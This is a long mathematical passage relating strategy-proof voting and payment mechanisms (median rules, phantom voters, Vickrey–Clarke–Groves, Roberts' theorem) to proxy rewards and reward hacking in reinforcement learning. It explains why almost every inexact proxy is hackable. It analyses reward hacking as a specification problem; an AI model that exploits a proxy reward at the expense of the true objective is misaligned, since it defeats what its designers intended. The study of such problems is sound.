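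In this case, we can prove the whole proxy theorem in a few lines. Suppose the true reward ranks the actions a, b, c from best to worst. Rescale it so that a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, and let u be the value of b. A proxy that reverses two actions is hackable, so consider a non-trivial proxy that reverses none. It must value a above c, so we can rescale it in the same way and let v be its value for b. If u and v differ, choose a number p between them. The lottery that gives a with probability p and c otherwise is worth p under both rewards, which is more than b is worth under one reward and less under the other. The proxy is therefore hackable unless u = v.

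This is essentially a classic result of decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries determine a person's utility function up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Neth points out that we can therefore ask whether a proxy fails without a unique set of numbers for the true utility function. For example, the utilities (3, 2, 0) represent the same preferences as (7, 5, 1), but different preferences from (3, 1, 0).

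The proxy theorem goes beyond this uniqueness result in two ways. It assumes only that the two rewards never rank lotteries in strictly opposite orders, so they might still have different ties. It also applies when the agent can choose only from a small region of lotteries. Suppose the agent chooses a with probability 0.8 and b and c with probability 0.1 each. Moving 0.01 of probability from b to a and another 0.01 from b to c lowers the expected reward by 0.01 under (3, 2, 0) and raises it by 0.01 under (3, 1, 0). Because expected utility is linear, the same disagreement appears around every lottery that gives b some probability, so confining an agent to nearly optimal policies does not remove it.

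With more states, potential shaping takes the place of the added constant. In a single state with potential Φ, shaping adds the constant γΦ − Φ to the reward of every action. With γ = 0.5 and Φ = −2, that constant is 1, so (3, 2, 0) becomes (4, 3, 1). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* derives the general version from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Preferences over lotteries of complete runs determine the reward up to positive scaling, changes to transitions that can never occur, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

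A designer can't learn from a ranking of the three actions whether the middle one is worth 2 or 1. Even a complete set of honest pairwise comparisons shows only that a beats b and b beats c. People who make mistakes can reveal more. One common model assumes that people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With a standard setting of this model, somebody with utilities (3, 2, 0) picks a over b about 73% of the time, against 88% for somebody with utilities (3, 1, 0). Given enough answers, the designer could work out the middle action's value from these frequencies. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* stresses that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data.

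### The value of the middle outcome

The utility of the middle outcome also decides whether some voters should lie, for example under plurality with random tie-breaking. In a version from Lederer, voter 1 ranks the outcomes a, b, c. Voting honestly leaves a three-way tie, while putting b first makes b win for certain. With utilities (3, 2, 0), honesty is worth 5/3 and the lie is worth 2. With (3, 1, 0), honesty is worth 4/3 and the lie is worth 1. The two utility functions rank the same two lotteries in opposite orders, which would make one reward hackable as a proxy for the other.

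However, a voter has far fewer lotteries to choose from than an agent. If ballots are counted by plurality, voter 1 can bring about only three results here: an equal chance of all outcomes, b for certain, or c for certain. Everyone who values a at 1, b at more than 1/2 and c at 0 ranks these results the same way, so utilities of (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) are equivalent over voter 1's options. The pair is hackable for an agent that can choose any lottery, because a 75% chance of a and a 25% chance of c is better than b under (1, 0.6, 0) but worse under (1, 0.9, 0).

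Letting voters report how much they value their middle outcome does not help a strategy-proof voting scheme that respects unanimity. By Hylland's theorem, every such scheme is a random dictatorship, which uses only each voter's favourite outcome. According to Brandl and colleagues, a similar conclusion holds even if voters can be indifferent between outcomes. So for the same three outcomes, a strategy-proof and unanimous scheme must ignore the middle value, which a safe proxy must get exactly right.

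These results don't contradict each other, since Hylland's theorem also adds nothing when there is one voter, because unanimity alone then requires the scheme to pick that voter's favourite. With two voters, the middle value would help the scheme find a compromise, but either voter could misstate it to pull the result towards their own favourite. An agent with a proxy is like the single voter, since it has nobody to compromise with.

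### Why chance helps one designer and hurts the other

Randomization makes more strategy-proof voting rules possible but makes almost every proxy reward hackable, because the designer randomizes in voting, whereas the agent randomizes in reward design.

If a voting rule can't use chance, two voters and three possible outcomes leave only two strategy-proof rules, one with each voter as dictator. If it can, the designer can also let voter 1 decide with probability q and voter 2 otherwise, for any q between 0 and 1. The old rules are still available, so the designer can't be worse off. For a proxy reward, chance adds policies to the agent's set, while the designer still has the same rewards to choose from. All the old pairs of policies remain, and the proxy might rank some of the new pairs in the wrong order. For example, suppose an agent has three actions, and the best is worth 1 and the worst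 0. If the agent has to pick a single action, the proxy can safely give the middle one any value between 0 and 1. Once the agent can mix its actions, only the exact value is safe.

Voters can also toss a coin to decide how to vote, but if no false ballot is better than an honest one, no lottery over false ballots is better either, because its value is an average of theirs. For the same reason, if action a is best under both the true reward and the proxy, no mixture of actions beats it under either. But the two rewards can still disagree about the rest of the ranking, as the comparison between b and the coin toss shows.

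A reward designer could also use chance, for example by drawing one of several proxies at random before training. *An agent thinks about the formal limits of making AI systems safe* similarly suggests that ensembles of models might be the counterpart of random dictatorship, but adds that models with the same training may not be independent. Drawing a ballot at random works because every voter wants their own ballot to be accurate in case it is drawn. The more basic difficulty is that drawing a proxy at random only determines which inaccurate reward the agent will pursue. If the true reward is (3, 2, 0), the proxies (3, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0) are both hackable, so the draw doesn't help. Training on their average, (3, 2, 0), would work, but only because the errors happen to cancel. If the second proxy were (3, 2.8, 0), the average would be (3, 1.9, 0), which is hackable.

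## Which limits on preferences make honest voting possible?

If a candidate whom every voter ranks first must always win, the only lottery rules under which nobody gains by lying are those that pick a dictator at random. Another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to drop its assumption that voters may hold any ranking. The proof for two voters relies on finding a ranking that would lead a voter to gain by lying, so it fails if nobody can hold that ranking.

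### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Preferences are single-peaked if the outcomes lie along a line, in the same order for everyone, and each voter likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite, or peak, on either side. Formally, if y lies between a voter's peak and z, the voter prefers y to z. The definition does not restrict comparisons between outcomes on opposite sides of the peak, so a voter with a peak at 5 may prefer 9 to 4. If a, b and c lie on the line in that order, voters can hold any of the six rankings except the two that put b last.

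Suppose an odd number of voters report their peaks and the middle report wins. If three voters have peaks at 2, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, the outcome is 5. The voter at 9 wants a higher outcome, but reporting 10 leaves the middle report at 5. The voter at 2 can change the outcome by reporting 6, but then the middle report is 6, which is further from 2.

Taking the average instead encourages exaggeration. Honest reports average about 5.33. If the voter at 9 reports 10, the average rises to about 5.67, which this voter prefers. Even the voter at 5 can gain by reporting 4, which makes the average exactly 5.

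To prove that the median rule is strategy-proof, we can fix every report except one voter's. The number of fixed reports is even, so two of them are in the middle, a lower one l and a higher one h. If the remaining voter reports a number between l and h, that number is the median. Any report below l makes l the median, and any report above h makes h the median. The voter's menu is therefore every outcome from l to h. For example, the menu of the voter at 9 runs from 2 to 5. An honest report gets the voter their peak if it is on the menu, and otherwise the end of the menu nearer to the peak. Because the voter's preferences are single-peaked, this is the best outcome available.

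Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) point out in *Arrow on domain conditions* that voters can't gain by lying together either. If everyone in a group prefers some higher number to a median of 5, all their peaks are above 5. Their honest reports are already above the median, so changing them can lower the median but never raise it. The median also beats every other outcome in a majority vote. For example, the voters at 2 and 5 prefer it to any higher number.

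### Phantom voters

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules are strategy-proof when voters have single-peaked preferences and report only their peaks. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, states the result for anonymous rules, which treat all voters equally: with n voters, such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it returns the median of the n reported peaks and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantom voters. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's results for any subset of the real line, so they cover a short list of tax rates as well as a continuous scale.

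With three voters there are four phantoms. If all four are at 4, then 4 always wins, even if every voter wants 7. A shared favourite always wins only if there is a phantom at each end of the scale. For example, if all three voters report 0, the median of the seven numbers is 0 only if a phantom is there too. The phantoms at the two ends cancel out, which leaves n − 1 that matter. With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, the two remaining phantoms can have very different effects:

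| Positions of the two phantoms | Outcome | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | The lowest peak wins |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | The middle peak wins |
| 10 and 10 | 9 | The highest peak wins |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 wins unless all the peaks are on the same side of it |

Phantoms give nobody a reason to lie, because the proof for the median rule does not depend on where the other reports come from.

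For two voters, we can prove that no other anonymous rule is strategy-proof and lets shared favourites win. Let f(x, y) be the outcome when the voters report peaks x and y, and let p = f(0, 10). Fix voter 1's report at x. Voter 2's menu, the set of outcomes voter 2 can get by varying y, then has no gaps. If it contained c and d but nothing between them, a voter 2 with a peak between c and d might prefer either one. The ballot records only the peak, so the rule would return the same outcome whichever one voter 2 preferred, and voter 2 would gain by lying in one of the two cases. The menu therefore contains everything from f(x, 0) to f(x, 10).

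If x = 0, the menu runs from 0 to p, so f(0, y) is the smaller of y and p. If x = 10, it runs from p to 10, so f(10, y) is the larger of y and p. Because the rule is anonymous, f(x, 0) = f(0, x), which is the smaller of x and p, and f(x, 10) = f(10, x), which is the larger. So for any x, the menu is everything between x and p. Voter 2 gets the point on it nearest their peak. That point is the median of x, y and p.

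### Small sets of rankings that force a dictator

Single-peakedness is a severe restriction, since only 16 of the 120 rankings of five outcomes are single-peaked along a given line. A much milder restriction can be enough to avoid a dictator, but the rules it allows may be hardly any better than dictatorship. *Dictatorial Domains* (Aswal, Chatterji and Sen, 1999; published in *Economic Theory* in 2003) shows that with three outcomes, ruling out any one of the six rankings is enough to avoid a dictator.

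Suppose there are three outcomes and nobody holds the ranking a, c, b, so everyone who ranks a first ranks b second. Let voter 1's favourite win unless it is a, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and b. Voter 2 has no reason to lie. Voter 1 misses their favourite only when it is a and voter 2 prefers b. They then get their second choice, and no other ballot from them could make a win. The same rule works with more outcomes under the same condition, which still allows 102 of the 120 rankings when there are five outcomes. But Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, call such a rule an "almost dictatorship", because voter 1 still decides nearly everything.

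Much smaller sets of rankings can force a dictator. Aswal and his co-authors call two outcomes connected if one allowed ranking puts them first and second and another puts them second and first. A domain, or set of allowed rankings, is linked if we can list the outcomes so that the second is connected to the first and each later one is connected to at least two before it. They proved that if there are at least three outcomes and all voters share a linked domain, then every strategy-proof rule that picks an outcome whenever all voters rank it first has a dictator.

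The two-voter proof given earlier helps explain why the theorem needs so few rankings. For each lie in that proof, we specify the voter's top two choices, and the rest of the ranking hardly matters. *Dictatorial Domains* shows that the pairs of top choices in a linked domain are enough for a proof. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) uses a stronger version of the theorem that allows ties below the top two places.

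With M outcomes, the smallest linked domains have 2M − 3 connections and two rankings for each, which makes 4M − 6 rankings.

| Outcomes | All rankings | Single-peaked rankings on a given line | Rankings in the smallest linked domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 34 |

With five outcomes, one set of 14 rankings can force a dictator, while a different set of 102 does not. Barberà and his co-authors conclude that a domain's structure matters more than its size. A single-peaked domain is not linked because only neighbours on the line can be connected, so no three outcomes are all connected to one another.

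Some domains force a dictator without being linked. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* describes one with four outcomes and only eight rankings, in which each outcome is connected to its two neighbours in a ring. Another example combines all the single-peaked rankings on a line with all the single-dipped ones, in which voters like an outcome more the further it is from their least favourite. This could happen when a town chooses a site for a stadium and some residents want it close to home while others want it far away. With three possible sites, the two kinds together include all six possible rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly. The full list of domains that force a dictator is still unknown.

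Forbidding even one outcome can also make a dictator unavoidable again. Suppose a club can elect either, both or neither of two candidates, X and Y, and each member's opinion of one candidate does not depend on whether the other gets in. The club can then hold a separate majority vote on each candidate, and nobody has a reason to lie. Now suppose the club must elect at least one of them, which leaves X alone, Y alone and both as the possible outcomes. A member who wants neither candidate may rank them X, Y, both or Y, X, both. One who wants both may rank them both, X, Y or both, Y, X. One who wants only X ranks them X, both, Y, and one who wants only Y ranks them Y, both, X. Since these are all six possible rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategy-proof rule that can elect each of the three outcomes has a dictator. Aswal and his co-authors prove that the same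 happens with two or more candidates, whichever single combination the club forbids.

### What well-behaved rules require

Other theorems show what voters' preferences must be like if a good voting rule exists. Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010), in *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, consider strategy-proof rules that are anonymous, use only each voter's favourite and choose any option that is every voter's favourite. If a rich enough domain has such a rule for an even number of voters, it must be semi-single-peaked. Conversely, every semi-single-peaked domain has such a rule for any number of voters.

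Two outcomes are linked if they can swap places at the top of an allowed ranking while the rest of the ranking stays the same. The richness condition requires a chain of links between any two outcomes. According to the theorem, the links must form a tree, meaning a network without loops. A line is the simplest case, but the theorem doesn't assume that the outcomes lie on one.

On a line, semi-single-peakedness is defined relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate and the threshold is 25%. A voter whose favorite rate is 10% must like rates less and less from 10% up to 25%, and must like every rate above 25% less than 25%. This voter may rank 45% and 50% in either order, and may place rates below 10% anywhere after 10%. A voter whose favorite rate is 40% must like rates less and less from 40% down to 25%, and must like every rate below 25% less than 25%. With five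 outcomes and the threshold in the middle, 44 rankings meet these conditions, compared with 16 that are single-peaked.

This greater freedom in preferences leaves fewer rules that make honest voting safe. The median with n − 1 phantoms at the 25% threshold is always safe. It chooses the highest peak if all the peaks are below 25%, the lowest if all are above it, and 25% if they lie on both sides. The ordinary median is no longer safe. Suppose three voters have peaks at 10%, 40% and 50%, so the median is 40%. The voter at 10% may prefer 50% to 40%, since both are above the threshold, and can get it by reporting a peak of 50%.

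Chatterji and Massó (2018) prove a similar result in *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness* that also allows infinitely many outcomes and voters who are indifferent between some of them. They again assume an even number of voters and an anonymous rule that uses only the voters' favourites and always picks a favourite they all share, but their richness condition depends on the rule. In their terms, x prevails over y if x wins when one voter's favourite is x and the other's is y. Under the median rule with a phantom at 4, for instance, 5 prevails over 9, but neither 2 nor 9 prevails over the other because 4 wins.

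They then show that preferences must be "semilattice single-peaked". For two voters, this means that a voter whose favourite is x likes the result of reporting x at least as much as the result of reporting any other z, whatever favourite the other voter reports. This is almost the definition of strategy-proofness, so we learn less from the theorem about the shape of preferences than its name suggests. Its main contribution is to show that the outcomes must have an order in which any two have a least upper bound, and that this bound wins when those two outcomes are the voters' favourites.

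These theorems don't rule out other restrictions. The club members' preferences over two candidates don't meet the chain condition of Chatterji, Sanver and Sen, because no two outcomes can swap places at the top without some other pair changing order too. Another example is single-crossing preferences, where we can line up the voters so that, for any two outcomes, everyone who prefers the higher one stands to the right of everyone who prefers the lower one. Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, proved that for these preferences, the anonymous strategy-proof rules under which an outcome wins if it is every voter's favourite are medians with every phantom at one end of the scale or the other. Each of these rules picks the peak in a fixed position, such as the lowest or the third lowest.

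Chatterji and Zeng describe preferences that are only partly single-peaked. A city is choosing a site along a railway. People in the suburbs can travel only by rail, so they prefer stations closer to home. The central stations also have a metro, so people who live there may rank the central stations in any order. If the rule uses only favourites, some voter acts as a dictator over the central stations. Suppose there are two voters, the stations are numbered from 0 to 10, and those from 4 to 6 are central. If voter 1's favourite is central, it wins. If voter 1's favourite is below 4, the median of 4 and the two favourites wins, and if it is above 6, the median of 6 and the two favourites wins. Voter 2 can affect the result only when voter 1 prefers a suburb.

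### Voters who do not fit the restriction

Domain restrictions are assumptions about voters' preferences, which the designer of a voting rule can't choose. Conitzer and Walsh raise this objection to the median rule, and add that rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked would only force voters with other preferences to misreport them.

Suppose a town chooses between low, medium and high school spending by taking the median of three votes. One parent would use a well-funded public school, but would otherwise pay for a private school and prefer low taxes. This parent ranks the options high, low, medium, which is not single-peaked. The other two voters report medium and low. If the parent honestly reports high, the median is medium, the parent's worst outcome. If the parent reports low instead, low wins. If the town asked for full rankings and accepted only single-peaked ones, the parent could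 not vote honestly.

The parent's unusual preferences give nobody else a reason to lie, because the proof that the median rule is strategy-proof considers one voter at a time and allows any reports from the others. But the median may no longer be the outcome that a majority prefers to every other. In this town, medium wins if everyone is honest, yet if the voter who reports medium ranks low second, a majority would choose low over medium.

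### Narrowing the possible rewards

Ruling out some true rewards in advance, as one might rule out some rankings in voting, does not make an inexact proxy safe on a policy set that contains an open set. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to each pair of rewards separately, so a given pair still ranks two policies in opposite orders after other rewards are ruled out. In voting, by contrast, ruling out a ranking can remove the only voter who would have gained by lying.

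Suppose an agent with a single state chooses a whole-number position from 0 to 10, and the designer knows that the true reward peaks at 5 and falls equally fast on both sides. Let the true reward at position x be −|x − 5| and the proxy be −(x − 5)². Both functions fit what the designer knows and rank the positions identically. But a coin toss between positions 5 and 10 has an expected true reward of −2.5 and an expected proxy reward of −12.5, while position 8 has a true reward of −3 and a proxy reward of −9. An agent that switched from the coin toss to position 8 would gain proxy reward and lose true reward.

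A useful proxy can be unhackable with every reward that remains possible only if it is equivalent to all the nontrivial ones. Those rewards would then be equivalent to one another, so the designer would already know how the true reward ranks every policy. Honest voting is possible under much looser limits. With ten outcomes on a line, voters can hold any of 512 single-peaked rankings, and the median rule is strategy-proof for all of them, even though the designer doesn't know which ranking each voter holds.

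Narrowing the possible rewards can still limit the harm from hacking. Suppose the best of three actions is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. A proxy that gives the middle action 0.65 can still be hackable, but its error is at most 0.05 on that action and zero on the other two. If a change of policy raises the proxy reward, any drop in the true reward is therefore less than 0.05 per step.

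The proxy theorem depends on the agent having a variety of policies, so the closest counterpart to restricting voters' preferences is restricting what the agent can do. If the agent on the line had to choose a single position without randomizing, −(x − 5)² would be a safe proxy for −|x − 5|.

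## Why do payments help, and could they help with rewards?

A restriction on preferences makes honest voting safe only if voters' real preferences satisfy it. Payments also depend on a restriction, which is that people want money and value an extra dollar the same whichever outcome wins. Many people come closer to satisfying this one. The designer can then charge people for the effect their reports have on everybody else, so that they can't gain by lying.

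### Values in money

People have quasi-linear preferences if their payoff is the value they place on the outcome minus the money they pay. Somebody who values a new library at 7 and pays 3 towards it has a payoff of 4. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* points out that money measures how much a person prefers one outcome to another. The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* add that money makes different people's values comparable, so we can add them up. But the total measures willingness to pay, so a rich person's wishes can count for more than a poor person's.

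The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when a result consists of an outcome and a list of payments, and people have quasi-linear preferences. The theorem requires that people may rank the possible results in any order. Quasi-linear preferences rule out some rankings, because nobody would rather pay more for the same outcome and nobody cares what the others pay.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

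In 1961, a year after his conjecture about voting rules, William Vickrey analysed auctions in which honest bidding is safe. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 studied public projects such as bridges (Milgrom 2012, *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*). The general method is named after all three.

Suppose a town can build a park, a library or a pool, and three residents value them as follows, in thousands of dollars.

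| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 11 |

The residents report these values, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported total, which is the library. Each resident then pays for the loss they cause the others. Without A, the pool would win, and B and C together would get 11 instead of 10, so A pays 1. Without B, the park would win, and A and C together would get 10 instead of 7, so B pays 3. Without C, the library would still win, so C pays nothing.

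A would prefer the park. If A claims to value it at 15, the park wins by 15 to 14. But B and C now get nothing instead of the 11 they would have had from the pool, so A pays 11 for a park worth 10, for a payoff of −1. Honesty would have given A a payoff of 4 − 1 = 3. Without payments, the lie would have worked, because A would have got a park worth 10 instead of a library worth 4.

To see why no other lie works either, write out A's payoff for any outcome x that wins. A gets their own value for x and pays 11 minus the value of x to B and C. The payoff is therefore

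A's value + B's value + C's value − 11,

which is the total value of x minus a constant. The constant is the highest total that B and C could reach without A, and A's report can't change it. The same calculation for B gives a constant of 10, and for C a constant of 11.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| A's payoff after payment | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| B's payoff after payment | 0 | 4 | 1 |
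| C's payoff after payment | −1 | 3 | 0 |

All three residents now rank the outcomes as the designer does. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported total, so A does best by reporting A's true values. This holds even if B and C lie. A's payoff is then A's true value plus their reported values, minus a constant, and an honest report from A still makes the mechanism maximise that payoff.

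In general, with reported values vⱼ and winning outcome x, person i pays

hᵢ − Σ vⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over everybody else and hᵢ can be any amount that doesn't depend on i's report. Clarke's choice for hᵢ, used in the example, is the highest total the others could reach without person i. Nisan shows that with this choice the mechanism never pays anybody, and that nobody with non-negative values ends up with a negative payoff. When the outcomes are possible winners of a single object, it becomes Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

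Payments also add prices to the menus that describe strategy-proof rules. Given what B and C report, A faces a price of 11 for the park, 1 for the library and nothing for the pool. A's report can't change these prices, only which option A gets. Nisan proves that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each person faces prices that their own report can't change and always gets the best option at those prices. The three residents have different favourites, so without money a rule could give each of them the best option on their menu only by shrinking some of the menus, but at these prices the library is the best option for all three.

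Nisan shows that, for a given choice of outcomes, the payments are unique except for the amounts hᵢ, so the designer has little freedom in setting them. Suppose a seller values an object at 0.3 and a buyer values it at 0.8. If nobody pays when there is no trade, the only strategy-proof way to make every worthwhile trade happen is to charge the buyer 0.3 and give the seller 0.8, so somebody else has to supply the missing 0.5.

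The mechanism also protects only against people who lie on their own, while the median rule for single-peaked preferences protects against groups too. If C claims to value the library at 6 instead of 3, the library still wins and nobody pays anything. C's payoff stays at 3, while A saves 1 and B saves 3, so the three could agree on the lie and share the savings.

### Roberts' theorem

Adding up everybody's values equally is not the only strategy-proof possibility. The designer can give people different weights and give each outcome x a fixed bonus c(x), and then pick the outcome with the highest value of

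c(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(x).

Such a rule is an affine maximiser. If A has a weight of 2 and the others have 1, the park wins 20 to 18. With equal weights and a bonus of 4 for the pool, the pool wins 15 to 14. The payments work as before, except that we divide each one by the person's weight, so A would pay 5.5 for the park instead of 11.

In 1979, Kevin Roberts proved that payments can make only affine maximisers strategy-proof if there are at least three outcomes, every outcome can win, and people may place any value, positive or negative, on any outcome. The weights in these rules cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. A dictatorship is the special case in which only one person has a positive weight. Without payments, only dictatorships are strategy-proof under these conditions, while payments allow every other choice of weights as well.

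Payments can't make every affine maximiser truthful. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) describes a rule that picks person 1's favourite outcome and breaks ties by choosing the one person 2 likes least. This is an affine maximiser with a weight of zero for person 2, but no payments can make person 2 honest. For payments to work here, the tie-breaking would also have to be strategy-proof.

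Roberts' theorem excludes some attractive rules, such as picking the outcome whose lowest value to anybody is highest. Suppose person 2 values x at 4 and y at 6, and both people value a third outcome at 0. If person 1 values x at 5 and y at 3, the lowest values are 4 for x and 3 for y, so x wins. If person 1 values x at 10 and y at 7, the lowest values are 4 for x and 6 for y, so y wins. Person 1 will report the first values honestly only if they pay at most 2 more for x than for y. But then, if they had the second values, they would prefer x by 3 and gain at least 1 by reporting the first values instead.

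With only two outcomes, many more rules are possible, as in the theorem without money. Carbajal and colleagues describe a broad class of them. For example, we could subtract each person's value for y from their value for x, cube the result, and choose x if the cubes add up to more than zero. No choice of weights and bonuses produces this rule. If three people have differences of 3, −2 and −2, the differences add up to −1, but the cubes add up to 11, so x wins. The first person pays about 2.52, because x would have lost if their difference had been any smaller than that.

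### How the proof works

In *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2009) call Roberts' own proof somewhat "magical". In *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, Mishra and Sen (2010) prove the theorem more easily for neutral rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so have no bonuses. They then derive the general theorem from this case.

We can describe each outcome by the list of values people give it, such as (4, 7, 3) for the library. Strategy-proofness implies that if x wins, and everybody's value for x rises by more than their value for any other outcome does, x still wins. Mishra and Sen use this to show that whether a neutral rule favours one list over another doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available. The rule therefore ranks all possible lists.

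This ranking has three properties. If everybody values x more than y, x ranks higher. Adding the same list of amounts to people's values for both x and y doesn't change their order, which makes sense because a person with quasi-linear preferences cares only about differences between outcomes. The ranking also has no sudden jumps.

Only weighted sums have all three properties. Suppose lists x and y are both at least as good as a list z. If the midpoint between x and y were worse than z, it would also be worse than x, so moving from x to the midpoint would make things worse. Moving from the midpoint to y adds the same amounts, so it would make things worse too. Then y would be worse than z, which is a contradiction. The lists at least as good as z therefore form a convex region, and so do the lists that z is at least as good as. A flat surface through z separates the two regions. The surfaces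 for different lists are parallel, because adding the same amounts everywhere shifts one onto another. The direction perpendicular to them gives the weights, and no weight is negative because raising everybody's value is always an improvement.

The proof that almost every proxy is hackable also relies on parallel flat surfaces, each connecting policies with the same return. In that proof, the surfaces follow directly from the definition of return, whereas here the designer needs them to achieve strategy-proofness.

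Mishra and Sen also show that if each person's values can be any numbers in some open interval, such as between 0 and 1, every neutral rule that payments can make strategy-proof still maximises a weighted sum of those values. Neutrality is reasonable for a city planner with no preference of their own between an opera house, a school and a park. It is not reasonable in auctions, which their result doesn't cover anyway because a bidder's value is always zero for any outcome in which somebody else gets everything.

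Without neutrality, the limits allow rules other than affine maximisers. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people, outcomes a, b and c, and values between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts 1.5 from a's total and picks the outcome with the highest total, except that c wins whenever person 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b and person 2 values c at least 0.5 less than b. Suppose person 1 values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, person 2 values b at 0.9 and c at 0.1, and both value a at 0.1. Then c wins, although b has the higher total, 1.0 against 0.8. If person 1 instead values c at 0.5 and person 2 values c at 0.3, the totals are the same, but b wins. Mishra and Sen give payments that make this rule strategy-proof, though it isn't an affine maximiser.

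### When a dollar matters more under one outcome

People with tight budgets don't have quasi-linear preferences, since each further dollar they pay matters more to them. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, worked out how far preferences can depart from quasi-linearity before mechanisms with payments stop working. Preferences must be parallel, so if you are indifferent between a free pool and a library that costs you 2, you are also indifferent between a pool that costs 1 and a library that costs 3, or a pool that costs 3 and a library that costs 5. How much a dollar matters to you may depend on how well off you are, but not otherwise on which outcome won.

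For parallel preferences, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism still works if it replaces each person's value for an outcome with the most they would pay to have it instead of getting their least favourite outcome for free. Ma and colleagues also extended Roberts' theorem to such preferences, following one of the proofs in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, 2009).

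A single non-parallel preference can break the mechanism. Suppose D values the park at 0, the library at 10 and the pool at 8. If the pool opened, D would spend most of their spare money on swimming, so each dollar paid to the town would lower their payoff by twice as much as it would with the library. Their payoff is 10 − p from a library at price p and 8 − 2p from a pool at price p. D would accept a library price up to 2 higher than the pool's if the pool were free, but up to 3 higher if the pool cost 1.

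The only other resident, E, has quasi-linear preferences. The price D faces for an outcome is the amount by which E prefers their own favourite to it. Consider two possible sets of values for E:

| E's values (park, library, pool) | D's prices (park, library, pool) | D's payoffs (park, library, pool) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | −3, 7, 8 | Pool |
| 7, 0, 4 | 0, 7, 3 | 0, 3, 2 | Library |

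The pool wins when E values it 3 more than the library, but the library wins when E values the pool 4 more. Whatever E has to pay, E would gain in the second case by reporting the values from the first, for the same reason that payments couldn't repair the rule about lowest values.

Ma and colleagues proved that no other prices help. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, everybody may have any quasi-linear preferences, and everybody, with at most one exception, may also have some preference that isn't parallel. Consider strategy-proof mechanisms that don't use chance, can choose any outcome, never pay anybody, and leave nobody worse off than if they got their least favourite outcome for free. Each of these mechanisms has a dictator, who picks their favourite outcome at fixed prices. With two people, this is true even if only one non-parallel preference is added for one of them. If at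 least two people are certain to have parallel preferences, the designer can avoid a dictator by counting only their values.

The conditions on payments don't matter if preferences can vary a little more. Suppose paying a dollar can lower each person's utility by either of two amounts, depending on the outcome. Then every deterministic, strategy-proof mechanism in which every outcome can win has a dictator, however close the two amounts are.

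### A payment to an agent is a change to its reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem. If the designer adds a payment P(s, a) to the proxy reward R₂(s, a), the agent's return is the sum of the two returns. A unit of payment is worth one unit of reward whatever the agent does, so the agent's preferences are quasi-linear by construction.

However, R₂ + P is also a proxy, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it. The cleaning robot with the proxy (1, 1, 0), for example, can clean each room with any probability. Paying it 1 for cleaning the kitchen gives it the true reward, (1, 1, 1), but paying it 0.99 or 1.5 still gives it a hackable proxy. Apart from rescaling and potential shaping, the only useful payment that is completely safe is the true reward minus the proxy, and a designer who could specify that difference could have used the true reward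 from the start.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments pass this test. A's original values of 10, 4 and 0 form a hackable pair with the totals of 10, 14 and 11, since A prefers the park to the library but the library has the higher total. A's payoffs after payment, −1, 3 and 0, are the totals minus 11, so they are equivalent to the totals even when we compare lotteries. The payments make each resident's payoff an unhackable proxy for total value.

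The designer doesn't need to know the total in advance, because the residents supply it. A's own values leave out how much each outcome is worth to B and C, and the payment adds exactly that amount. B and C report their values honestly because the same mechanism gives them a reason to.

To use payments with rewards, the designer would need a source for the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out, and that source must not gain from misreporting it. If the true reward is the total value to several people, they are the obvious source, and the designer could use payments to keep them honest. But they might have to report far more than the residents in the example, who each report only three numbers. On a board of 64 squares with four moves, a full report has 256 numbers, one for each move from each square.

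Payments remove the motive for false reports but don't correct mistaken ones, so people also have to know what they want. Suppose B honestly believes that the library is worth 2 to them, when it would be worth 7. The totals become 10, 9 and 11, and the pool wins with a true total of 11, instead of the library with 14. B's payoff is 1 instead of 4, even though B reported honestly.

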